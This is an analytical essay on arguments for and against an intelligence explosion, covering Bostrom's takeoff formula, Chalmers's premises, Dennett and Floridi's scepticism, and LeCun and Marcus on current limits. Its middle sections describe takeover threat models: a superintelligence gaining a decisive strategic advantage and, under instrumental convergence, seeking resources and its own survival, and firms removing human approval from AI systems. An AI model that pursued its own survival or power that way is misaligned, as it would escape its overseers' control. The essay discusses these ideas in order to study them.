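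In symbols, the formula is d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *I* is intelligence, *O* is optimization power, *R* is recalcitrance and *t* is time. If human researchers make a constant effort and recalcitrance is also constant, intelligence grows linearly.

Now suppose that the machine does the research, and that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence. There are several possibilities, in which *k* is a constant and *I*₀ is the intelligence at the start:

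- If recalcitrance is constant, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*. The solution is *I* = *I*₀e^(*kt*), which is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*². The solution is *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *kI*₀*t*), which becomes infinite when *t* = 1/(*kI*₀).
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, d*I*/d*t* = *k*. The extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra ability, and growth is linear again.
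- If recalcitrance rises as *I*², d*I*/d*t* = *k*/*I*. The solution is *I* = √(*I*₀² + 2*kt*), so in the long run intelligence grows only as the square root of time.

The table compares four self-improving machines that all start with an intelligence of 1 and a growth rate of 0.1 a year.

| How recalcitrance behaves | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
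| Falls as 1/*I* | 5 | 9 | 9.9 |
| Constant | 7 | 23 | 46 |
| Rises as *I* | 10 | 90 | 990 |
| Rises as *I*² | 15 | 495 | about 50,000 |

All four machines use their whole intelligence to improve themselves. One becomes a hundred times as intelligent within ten years, while another takes about fifty thousand years. An explosion therefore requires both self-improvement and recalcitrance that rises slowly, stays constant or falls.

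Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would prevent any real machine from becoming infinitely intelligent, even if a finite supply of energy were the only limit. Recalcitrance therefore cannot keep falling in the way that leads to infinite intelligence in the mathematics, though a machine could far surpass human intelligence before the fall stopped.

The formula does not help us choose between the rows of the table. *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of the online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists the formula as true by definition. Recalcitrance is effort divided by the progress it produces, so any history of machine intelligence fits the formula, including one in which progress becomes very slow. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, and Bostrom calls the formula "merely qualitative" until it has one. The case for an explosion therefore depends on his reasons for expecting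 high optimization power and low recalcitrance.

### Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast or moderate takeoff

Bostrom expects optimization power, the effort put into improving a system's intelligence, to rise once machines reach human level, because success will attract money and researchers. The machine may also pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which most of its improvement comes from its own work. Each gain in intelligence then adds to the effort behind the next.

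*Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Researchers might lack only one insight needed for a much better machine, and finding it would produce a sudden jump. A machine that learned to read with human understanding could quickly absorb the whole internet. Its owners could buy many times more hardware for it. People may also overestimate recalcitrance because they regard every machine below human level as stupid and so fail to notice its progress. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one.

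The summary's writer found this unconvincing. A machine would probably have to read most of the internet to reach human level, and its developers would probably have bought a lot of hardware by then. If so, these sources of rapid growth would already be used up. One participant in the discussion suggested that machines below some threshold might be unable to use such resources at all, but conceded that someone would then have to explain the threshold.

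The language models of the 2020s support the writer's objection. Developers trained them on much of the public internet, using enormous numbers of chips, while the models were still well below human level in many respects. But somebody could still have a last insight, such as a method that learns far more from the same text and chips. The text and hardware to use it would already be available.

It is also unclear how close the crossover is. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, this saves them about 0.05% of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. The feedback would be strong only if Google's products did most of its staff's work. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on machines taking over most of AI research, and on recalcitrance not rising fast enough to cancel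 their contribution. Thorstad (2024) is among the philosophers who dispute this kind of growth.

### From takeoff to danger

Bostrom next argues that a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other power on Earth could stop it from getting its way. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review that restates the book's argument as a list of premises, includes this claim as one of them.

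One project is more likely to get so far ahead if takeoff is fast. If the leading project is six months ahead of its rivals and takeoff lasts a week, it will have a superintelligence before any rival has begun takeoff. If takeoff lasts thirty years, a six-month lead matters much less. Doubts about a fast takeoff are therefore also doubts about this step. Several superintelligences could be dangerous too, however, and Bostrom gives a chapter to worlds with more than one.

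The argument that this power would be dangerous depends on two further claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an intelligent machine would not necessarily have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things as means to those goals, such as resources and their own survival.

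Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than its reputation suggests. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, summarizes the conclusion as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. "Default" here means what would happen without a successful effort to prevent it. Showing that catastrophe is not certain therefore does not contradict Bostrom.

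### Chalmers's three premises

Besides "AI" at the level of an average human or above, Chalmers uses the term "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
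3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods, so it also means roughly within centuries. He thinks it would be reasonable to replace "decades" with "years", but his argument doesn't require it. If the passage from AI to AI++ took several decades, Bostrom would classify it as a slow takeoff, which he considers improbable. A critic could therefore refute Bostrom's prediction about speed without weakening Chalmers's conclusion.

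Chalmers uses the emulation and evolutionary arguments to support the claim that there will be AI. His extension premise is that if there is AI, AI+ will follow, and his amplification premise is that if there is AI+, AI++ will follow.

The extension premise rests on the claim that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Chalmers points out that having better sex does not make our babies geniuses. Machine learning does seem extendible, because engineers can improve the learning method and train the system for longer.

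Brain emulation creates a difficulty for the extension premise. Chalmers later relied mainly on the emulation argument to show that AI will exist, but making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the brain it copies. Running it faster doesn't help either, because he does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. An emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could be a superintelligence for Bostrom without even being AI+ for Chalmers. Chalmers answers that emulations would help people find an extendible method, since fast emulated researchers could work on the problem and experiments on emulated brains could reveal how intelligence works. This is plausible, but it makes the extension premise partly a forecast about what those researchers would discover.

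Opponents could also say that humans are already near the highest possible intelligence, or that we can create intelligence only up to our own level. Chalmers finds both ideas unlikely because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum, or if our ability to design minds ended exactly at the human level.

### The amplification premise

The amplification premise is a more exact version of Good's reasoning. If each machine designs a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, there will be AI++ after enough generations. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that a more intelligent system is always better, in the same proportion, at designing other intelligent systems.

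If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence will level off only about 21% above the original designers' level, even though every generation is more intelligent than the last.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that a 10% gain in ability might well produce breakthroughs that lead to a further gain of more than 10%. He suggests that Alan Turing and an average person differ relatively little in design ability, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. The example isn't strong evidence for the proportionality thesis, because Turing built on the work of earlier mathematicians and a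 single success doesn't show how much each further gain in ability would achieve.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements will reach a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his argument requires every improvement to be at least a certain size, so the objection does not reveal an error in its logic. Chalmers is right, but his reply does not show that real improvements would stay that large.

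The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++, because an ordinary computer cannot create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that AI++ needn't compute such things. If humans are equivalent to ordinary computers, then so are mice, and the difference between a mouse and Einstein lies entirely within what ordinary computers can do. An ordinary computer may be able to surpass Einstein by just as much.

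The proportionality thesis does not determine how long each generation takes. Suppose again that forty-nine generations each add 10%. If every generation takes a year, the process takes forty-nine years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% longer than the last, the process takes more than a thousand years, and if each later one takes 10% less time, it takes under ten. Chalmers therefore supports "soon after" with the separate premise that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain.

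Faster hardware could in theory produce what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. If machines double their own speed after two years of work, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. This assumes that thinking is the only part of the work that takes time. If manufacturing the new chips always took six months, forty-nine generations would take at least twenty-four years, however quickly the machines thought, though that would still count as "within decades".

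### Capacities that amplify themselves

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single, measurable thing, so Chalmers restates his argument without the word "intelligence". The new version requires a self-amplifying capacity, *G*, meaning that systems with more *G* are proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. It also requires that people can create a system with more *G* than they have. Programming ability is a plausible example, since a better programmer might write a program that is even better at programming.

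An explosion in programming ability alone would not be superintelligence. Chalmers also requires *G* to be linked to some other capacity we care about, *H*, such as the ability to do science, wage war or make peace. The link can be loose. A large increase in programming ability might be needed for a small increase in scientific ability, but as long as enough of *G* always produces more *H*, an explosion in *G* will lead to an explosion in *H*.

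The link could also be indirect. A brilliant programmer who knows little medicine may be able to build a system that is excellent at it. Chalmers suggests that machines might become better at creating happy systems without being happier themselves. He says it is a substantive open question how closely different abilities are connected. Correlations between abilities in humans may not hold in machines, and a machine that can write programs may not be much good at settling a labor strike.

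Critics can object to this version in three ways. There may be no self-amplifying capacity, because improvement stops or its returns diminish. There may be such a capacity, but it may be too weakly linked to the abilities that matter. Or machines and people may have the necessary capacities but never use them, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of motivation. Chalmers thinks the last group includes the most serious obstacles, and that a lack of motivation is the most likely of all.

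Chalmers aimed to make opponents choose which step of his argument they reject, but he only partly succeeded. In his reply to the 26 commentaries, he counted about seven that were wholeheartedly sceptical of an intelligence explosion, only three of which engaged with his arguments in detail.

### What they said about dates

Bostrom's published views on timing have varied. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) thought that superhuman AI was not imminent and might take decades or centuries, though the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be much quicker.

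In the preface to the 2014 book, Bostrom writes that he is not arguing that a big breakthrough is near, or that anyone can predict its date precisely. He thought it "somewhat likely" to happen during the century. Combined surveys of experts gave median estimates of a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom thought these estimates gave too little probability to later dates, and that the chance of having no human-level AI even by 2100 was greater than 10%. But he expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI sooner than the experts did, who gave it a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

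Bostrom was also suspicious of confident predictions. Since the 1940s, forecasters had been saying that human-level AI was about twenty years away. He observed that twenty years is near enough to attract attention but may be long enough that the forecaster retires before the prediction can be checked. He added that these failed predictions do not show that AI is impossible or will never arrive.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, not when it will arrive. His simplest calculation compares 40 more years of life without superintelligence with 1,400 years if it succeeds and cures ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so even a 97% risk would be acceptable. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the highest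 acceptable risk would be about 33%. The calculation also counts only people who are already alive. In more elaborate versions, the best choice is often to delay for a few years to make the technology safer. None of this implies that superintelligence is close, though Bostrom did say elsewhere in 2026 that he saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In the 2019 debate that Brockman hosted, he still did not expect human-level AI within twenty years, and he put superintelligence more than fifty years away. So he argued for superintelligence while giving a forecast that many of today's sceptics would be comfortable with.

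Neither argument needs superintelligence to be imminent, so a critic who shows only that it won't arrive soon has refuted neither. When the engineer Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI was far from human level, Chalmers answered that this might cast doubt on forecasts of years, and perhaps of decades, but gave little reason to doubt forecasts of centuries. In *Five ways superintelligence revolution might happen*, a short article from the time of his book, Bostrom recommended using the time available, "be it long or short", to work on controlling superintelligence.

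Chalmers's argument does have a time limit. The economist Robin Hanson told him that its conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in three hundred years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. The limit of centuries is therefore part of his claim, and someone who expects no human-level AI for a thousand years appears to disagree with him. But they may not actually disagree if the delay is because nobody wants to build it. Chalmers counts a lack of motivation as a defeater, and Dennett expected never to see conscious AI mainly because he thought it would not be worth making.

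## Possible but never built: Dennett, Floridi and their critics

A technology can be possible and still never exist, either because nobody wants it or because nobody works out how to make it. Dennett relied mainly on the first reason when he doubted that people would build artificial minds, and Floridi relied on the second. Both stated their views before AI companies began selling chatbots and agents, so later events provide a test.

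### Dennett's preference for tools

In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, an essay adapted from the book *Possible Minds*, Dennett (2019) calls general AI "possible in principle but not desirable". He argues that the world already has more than enough conscious agents for any job that needs one, and that for everything else people need intelligent tools, which have no rights and no feelings to hurt.

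Dennett also doubted that an artificial agent could make a credible promise. He once asked his students at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The hard part is deterring the robot from breaking the contract, not making it understand the clauses or hold a pen. A court can imprison a person who breaks a contract, but prison barely inconveniences a machine, and dismantling the machine doesn't kill it if somebody has kept its software. Backups would change human behaviour too. Someone who saved a copy of themselves on Friday could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and, if the dive killed them, be restored from the copy on Sunday.

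This is a good reason not to give machines the legal standing of people, but a weak reason to expect that nobody will build them. Being easy to copy makes a machine a poor party to a contract, but it also makes the machine cheap labour, which gives people a motive to build it.

Dennett also thought the work would be enormous. He judged its scale by Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson took person-centuries to design and used thousands of times more energy than a brain. In the 2019 debate, Dennett put Watson at less than one percent of an intelligent, conscious AI. He said that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many more person-centuries, and that nobody yet knew how to do it.

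Dennett worried more that people would come to depend on tools that are not superintelligent. Drivers with satellite navigation forget how to read maps, and hardly anyone can still work out a square root by hand. He also disliked what he called "Disneyfication", the humanlike touches that make a program seem to understand more than it does. It takes very little to fool people. He once took a teaching assistant to see Cog, a robot at MIT whose arm was clamped to a bench, and when she shook its hand she screamed that it was alive. He wanted governments to license the operators of powerful AI systems, as they license pharmacists, and to refuse a licence to anyone who couldn't spot a system's weaknesses.

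In an earlier exchange, Dennett had suggested that our dependence on the internet deserved more attention than the singularity. Chalmers replied that the singularity could still be important even if internet dependence mattered more. The two dangers may be connected, since people who can't manage without AI would find it hard to switch off a dangerous system.

### Who would keep the human in the loop?

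In the debate that Brockman hosted, Chalmers called Dennett's picture beautiful but doubted that it was realistic. A navigation app is a tool in Dennett's sense, because it shows a route and leaves the driving to a person. But after showing drivers routes for years, Tesla added a "navigate on autopilot" button, and the car began to follow some of the routes itself. Chalmers expected the same to happen in war. At first an AI system would only advise a soldier on targets, but once it was much faster and better than the soldier, a country in a serious conflict would let it fire. He thought the same would happen in stock trading and science.

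Chalmers didn't expect declarations of principle to prevent this. He had attended a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI, including one about avoiding an arms race. He had also asked an audience at the US military academy at West Point whether superintelligence should be prevented. They said no, on the grounds that an American superintelligence would be better than a Chinese one.

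Dennett accepted that this was a real problem. He said people don't want very autonomous machines, and described a cartoon in which a self-driving car objects to its "slave name" when its owner only wants to go to the market. If market pressure made genuinely autonomous AI inevitable, he said, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed". But he was not deathly afraid, because he thought people who expected such AI soon had underestimated the difficulty by orders of magnitude.

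Dennett's answer gives reasons to hope that nobody builds autonomous AI, and to expect a delay, but it doesn't show that nobody will build it. The people who decide may not suffer most of the harm. Suppose two trading firms are each deciding whether to let an AI system trade without human approval. A firm that does so takes $3 million of business from its rival, but the added risk of a crash costs each firm an average of $2 million. Whatever its rival does, a firm is $1 million better off if it stops requiring approval. But if both do so, the gains cancel out and each ends up $4 million worse off than if neither had.

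Nobody has to be stopped from building Dennett's bridge across the Atlantic, since whoever paid for it would lose money. But to keep humans in the loop, governments would have to change the firms' incentives, and competing countries would have to restrain one another. This is not hopeless, since many countries have outlawed human reproductive cloning and nobody is known to have cloned a person. However, cloning offers no great commercial or military advantage.

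In a question sent to the debate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether there was a middle ground between tools and conscious beings, such as a program that pursues goals with great competence but has no consciousness. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious in any interesting way. His points about surplus conscious agents, rights and hurt feelings therefore do not apply to highly competent systems without consciousness. This is a larger gap in his argument, because superintelligence scenarios are about such systems.

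Dennett and Chalmers also meant different things by "autonomy". Dennett treated it as another word for free will. Chalmers meant only that a system has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them, and he thought this was what mattered for human safety.

Events have favoured Chalmers on autonomy, in his sense of the term. AI companies now sell not only tools that advise but also agents that write software, use websites and work through long tasks with little supervision, although people still set most of their goals. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes Altman's remark that OpenAI is "before anything else" a superintelligence research company, and OpenAI defines AGI in terms of "highly autonomous systems".

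Dennett may have been roughly right about the amount of work required, but a thousand engineers do ten person-centuries of work in a year, and investors have been willing to pay for it.

Dennett's prediction that we won't see conscious AI remains open. According to *AI and Consciousness*, a mainstream view among leading experts is that conscious AI has a substantial probability of arriving in the near term. Others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block, think it is far off if it is possible at all. Dennett's main reason was that nobody needs a conscious machine, but one could still appear as a by-product if consciousness turned out to come with the abilities that companies are trying to build.

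### Whether superintelligence would be worth building

Some people think human-level AI would be worth having but superintelligence would not. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) notes that some proposals to suspend research specifically target superintelligence.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, defends this distinction on philosophical grounds. A human-level machine could take over dangerous jobs and drudgery, which would justify some risk in developing it. The case for superintelligence rests on larger promises, such as fixing the climate. Some enthusiasts propose using much more energy for AI now, even if this worsens climate change in the short term, so that superintelligence can solve it later.

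The draft's main argument against them is a dilemma. A superintelligence with the greatest possible ability in every dimension of intelligence might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to help with the climate. A more limited machine would be easier to build, but it might lack the abilities the problem requires.

The draft adds that problems like climate change are hard partly because huge numbers of people and institutions would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution must work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and there may be no such solution for even a very intelligent machine to find.

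The draft also draws on a 2024 paper in which Dennett argued that humanlike intelligence requires a high degree of autonomy. A machine that solves problems we can't solve would need the freedom to set goals, gather information and make plans. With that freedom, it could also adopt goals that are bad for people. If this is right, Dennett's preference for tools over agents becomes harder to satisfy as the tools improve.

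The dilemma leaves out a wide range of machines. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to be far more intelligent than people, but it doesn't have to be as intelligent as possible. It could also help with the climate without persuading every government to make sacrifices. If it designed much cheaper batteries and reactors, people would switch to them to save money, and less cooperation would be needed. For other problems, ignorance is a larger part of the difficulty. Bostrom's calculations about when to launch superintelligence give most weight to a cure for ageing, which is mainly a problem in biology.

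The draft is more convincing on the narrower question of whether to accept a known harm now for a speculative benefit. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving in time and solving the problem, the benefit would have to be more than twenty times the harm for the gamble to be worthwhile on average. Someone who expects an almost unlimited benefit will still take that gamble. The draft replies that such estimates rest on wishful thinking, and that its opponents should provide evidence for them.

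The failure of Dennett's prediction about autonomy therefore doesn't refute his claim about value, since people may build superintelligence even though it would be better not to. But that makes his claim a reason to prevent superintelligence rather than to dismiss the scenarios. Prevention would be unnecessary if superintelligence, like a bridge across the Atlantic, were never going to be built.

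### Floridi's complaint against both sides

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), Floridi mocks two opposing "churches". The Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may come to dominate humanity, and that the present generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign. The AItheists believe that computers only manipulate symbols and so can never think, know or be conscious, and they conclude that there is nothing to discuss.

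Floridi uses Searle as his example of an AItheist and agrees with much of what Searle says about computers. But he objects that AItheists treat computers as little more than electric typewriters. Machines that understand nothing can still outperform us at more and more tasks, and can transform work, friendship, politics and war.

Floridi uses "true AI" to mean something like HAL 9000, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He considers it logically possible but "utterly implausible", and the 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* repeats the phrase. He argues that we have no idea how to begin engineering it, not least because we understand so little about our brains and our own intelligence. He bet that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, before 16 July 2018, and none did. If he had lost, he had promised to eat a plateful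 of aubergine, which he hates.

If Floridi means that people must understand intelligence before they can build it, the history of technology has plenty of counterexamples. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Aleksander had made a similar objection to Chalmers, claiming that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds. Chalmers replied in 2012 that people could copy a brain by brute force and study the copy later, and that machine learning or artificial evolution might take a route quite different from human intelligence.

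Engineers trained language models to predict text, without a theory of how the brain produces language, and these models hold conversations, write programs and help to prove theorems. So ignorance about the brain isn't enough to make human-level AI implausible.

A weaker version of Floridi's reason is that nobody knows how to build the kind of mind he means, whatever else machines can do. He has pointed out that nature also produced the solar system, and that understanding it would not enable us to build one. The comparison is less discouraging than it sounds. We can't build a solar system because we can't move that much matter, but a brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Brains are hard to build because they are complex, and engineers who don't copy the brain may be able to avoid much of that complexity.

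In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) sets a fair standard for changing his verdict. Someone would have to point to something in present or foreseeable computer science that makes ultraintelligence even remotely plausible, and he thought nothing did. He wrote that present machines have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros always gives zero. He added, using an image he attributes to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that climbing a tree is not the first step towards the moon.

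The argument about zeros works only if machines score zero. They clearly don't if intelligence is measured by performance. They might if it means understanding, but then we can't infer from the score how well future machines will perform. The tree is a better image, because a method can make real progress and still stop far short of its goal. But Floridi doesn't say how far current methods can go. His 2022 example of a machine with familiar limitations was GPT-3, and engineers have since gone far beyond it with methods developed from the same approach.

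### Two objections to Chalmers's argument

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticised Chalmers's reasoning after hearing him lecture on the singularity in New York in 2009. Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had not defined human-level AI or the two levels above it, and had left it to the audience to show why one level would not lead to the next. He also thought the phrase "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless proven false.

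Chalmers's published version answers some of these complaints. It defines the levels by comparison with people and mice, and gives reasons for each premise. But the comparison with mice doesn't measure intelligence, so nobody could use it to tell exactly when a machine had become superintelligent. The complaint about defeaters is partly right. Chalmers's claim has content, since it implies that machines won't get stuck simply because intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. But his defeaters are so broad that a person could accept the argument and still expect no superintelligence.

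Pigliucci suspected that intelligence, though a product of the physical brain, might not be algorithmic in the way computer programs are. He reasoned that computers already far exceeded the human mind in speed and computing power without coming close to being intelligent, so speed and power could not be what was missing. This was a reasonable inference in 2009. Engineers later found that neural networks, an old idea, worked far better with much more computing power and data, so power was at least part of what was missing.

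In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz says that Chalmers's argument proves "both too much and too little". It proves too much because, if it were sound, the singularity would probably have happened already. Prinz relies on Bostrom's simulation argument. If superintelligent beings are likely to exist, they will probably run many simulations of worlds like ours. Simulated people would then greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we could build a superintelligence that threatened them.

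Chalmers had some sympathy for the simulation argument, but he doubted that our creators would be watching. Superintelligent scientists might run millions of simulated universes overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. They could take precautions against anything escaping. Prinz had also suggested that we might destroy ourselves by more ordinary means, such as disease or weapons, and Chalmers accepted this as a defeater.

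Prinz's argument is of little use to someone who wants to dismiss superintelligence scenarios, because it depends on the assumption that superintelligence is likely to arise somewhere and it replaces one catastrophe with another.

### Agency without intelligence

Since the arrival of large language models, Floridi has developed a different account of what AI is. He defines an agent as something that acts on the world, learns from the results and can change its own rules. A river changes its valley but doesn't learn from it. Floridi thinks an AI system can do all three without any intelligence. In the editorial *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he applied this idea to ChatGPT and similar systems. In a Spanish article of the same year, Floridi (2023) wrote that such models don't reason or understand, and are not a step towards the AI of science fiction.

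Floridi (2026) keeps to this view in his most recent book, *Esto no es inteligencia*, the Spanish edition of a book first published in Italian in 2025. He predicts that people will come to say "AI" as they say "horsepower", without taking the term literally. He considers artificial agency as revolutionary as a new form of intelligence would be. He also argues that a technology bubble and stories about ultraintelligence reinforce each other. That may be so, but investors can exaggerate the prospects of a technology that is advancing quickly, as they did with railways.

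Critics also object to Floridi's use of the word "agency". Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, quotes Floridi's line "We have liberated agency from intelligence" and objects that ChatGPT is not a free-standing system. Wong (2025) includes Floridi among several writers who assume that artificial systems can act and do not ask how artificial agency is possible. If these critics are right, even Floridi credits machines with too much when he attributes agency to them.

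The choice of word makes little difference to superintelligence scenarios. Floridi himself expects machines to perform more and more tasks, including some beyond human abilities. As with Searle's Chinese room, what they can do does not depend on whether they understand anything.

Floridi's more substantial argument for expecting limits is that machines without understanding succeed because people have "enveloped" the world in devices and data that suit them. A dishwasher can clean plates without washing them as a person does because somebody has built a box in which spraying hot water is enough. Driverless cars similarly benefit from detailed maps and clear road markings. If machines can succeed only inside such envelopes, they will match people everywhere only if people adapt every environment to them.

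This explanation fits the uneven abilities of AI in 2026 fairly well. Software and formal mathematics, unlike an unfamiliar kitchen, are ready-made envelopes, because everything in them is already in symbols and a computer can often check the result. The explanation works less well for ordinary conversation, which people did not design for computers. An envelope can also be very large. A system confined to what people do through computers could still affect banking, research, government and war.

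Dennett called the underlying idea "competence without comprehension", and his examples included evolution and ordinary computers. The distinction still matters in practice, because competence in one situation may not carry over to another. Floridi's example is a chess program that keeps playing when the building catches fire, whereas a human player would hear the alarm and leave. Engineers can connect the program to the alarm, but only if they have thought of fires. People also tend to trust a fluent system in situations where nobody has tested it.

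Floridi and Dennett have similar worries on this point. In an Italian interview, *Il silenzio morale di Wittgenstein oggi è una colonna nel database*, Floridi said he was surprised by how quickly ChatGPT entered people's homes, though not by the kind of thing it was. He was also surprised by how casually people handed over parts of their mental lives to it without asking for many guarantees.

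## Whether human-level AI is coming soon

Dennett and Floridi expected the world to remain without true AI indefinitely. Many critics make the weaker claim that human-level AI will not arrive within the next few years (by about 2030, as of December 2026). Some argue that present methods lack something essential. Others point to the slow spread of earlier technologies, or to the many forecasters who wrongly expected human-level AI soon.

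### LeCun on models of the world

LeCun has long argued that language models lack a model of the world, meaning an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next and what would happen after a different action. Language models learn to predict the next word of a text, and writers leave out most of what everyone knows from experience. A toddler who pushes a cup towards the edge of a table has a model of this kind, because she expects the cup to fall. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed that machines should also learn mainly by watching the world, and plan by running the simulation forward.

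LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. He thought that no text explains this. Just over a year later, language models were correctly answering questions about his example. Text evidently contains more about the world than he supposed. Kenneth Li and colleagues had found a simpler case in 2022. They trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then work out where the pieces stood from the network's internal activity, although the training data did not describe the board.

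LeCun also argues that errors accumulate as a language model writes its answer piece by piece. Suppose that each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 words succeeds 37% of the time, but an answer of 10,000 words succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. By this reasoning, language models should almost always fail at long tasks.

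AI models can repair their errors, so the chance of a correct result need not shrink with every step. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If each line of the original had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an irreparable error, the whole proof would have had about one chance in 36 million of being correct. That calculation doesn't apply because when the checker rejects a faulty step, the model tries again.

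LeCun's case is stronger where machines have to see and act. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a test with 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six AI models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5, then among the strongest models at reasoning and programming, got 3.5%. Companies have released better models since that test in July, so the scores are out of date, but they show that skill with text and code can carry over poorly to examining a picture closely.

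How much this matters depends on what "human-level" includes. A machine that could do any desk job would transform the economy even if it couldn't install a kitchen. But a machine that couldn't reliably read a diagram would not match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and it couldn't do the work of a nurse.

### Marcus on reliability

Marcus's objection concerns generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. In the 1990s, he trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, so that 1010 produced 1010. He used only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. A person would guess that the rule is to copy the input. The network instead learned that the last digit is always 0, so when Marcus showed it 1111, it answered 1110.

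Marcus concluded that such networks do well near their training examples and badly far from them. A huge training set leaves few questions far from every example, which hides the weakness but doesn't remove it. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that making the networks bigger would not solve the problem.

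If Marcus were right, AI systems should do worst on problems nobody has solved before, such as those in research mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict in 2025 how far AI would get in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November.

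Marcus could fairly answer that Lean is a symbolic program, and that a language model working with a proof checker is the sort of combination he recommended. This would confirm part of his diagnosis, but it would not strengthen the case against human-level AI arriving soon, because engineers are already building such systems.

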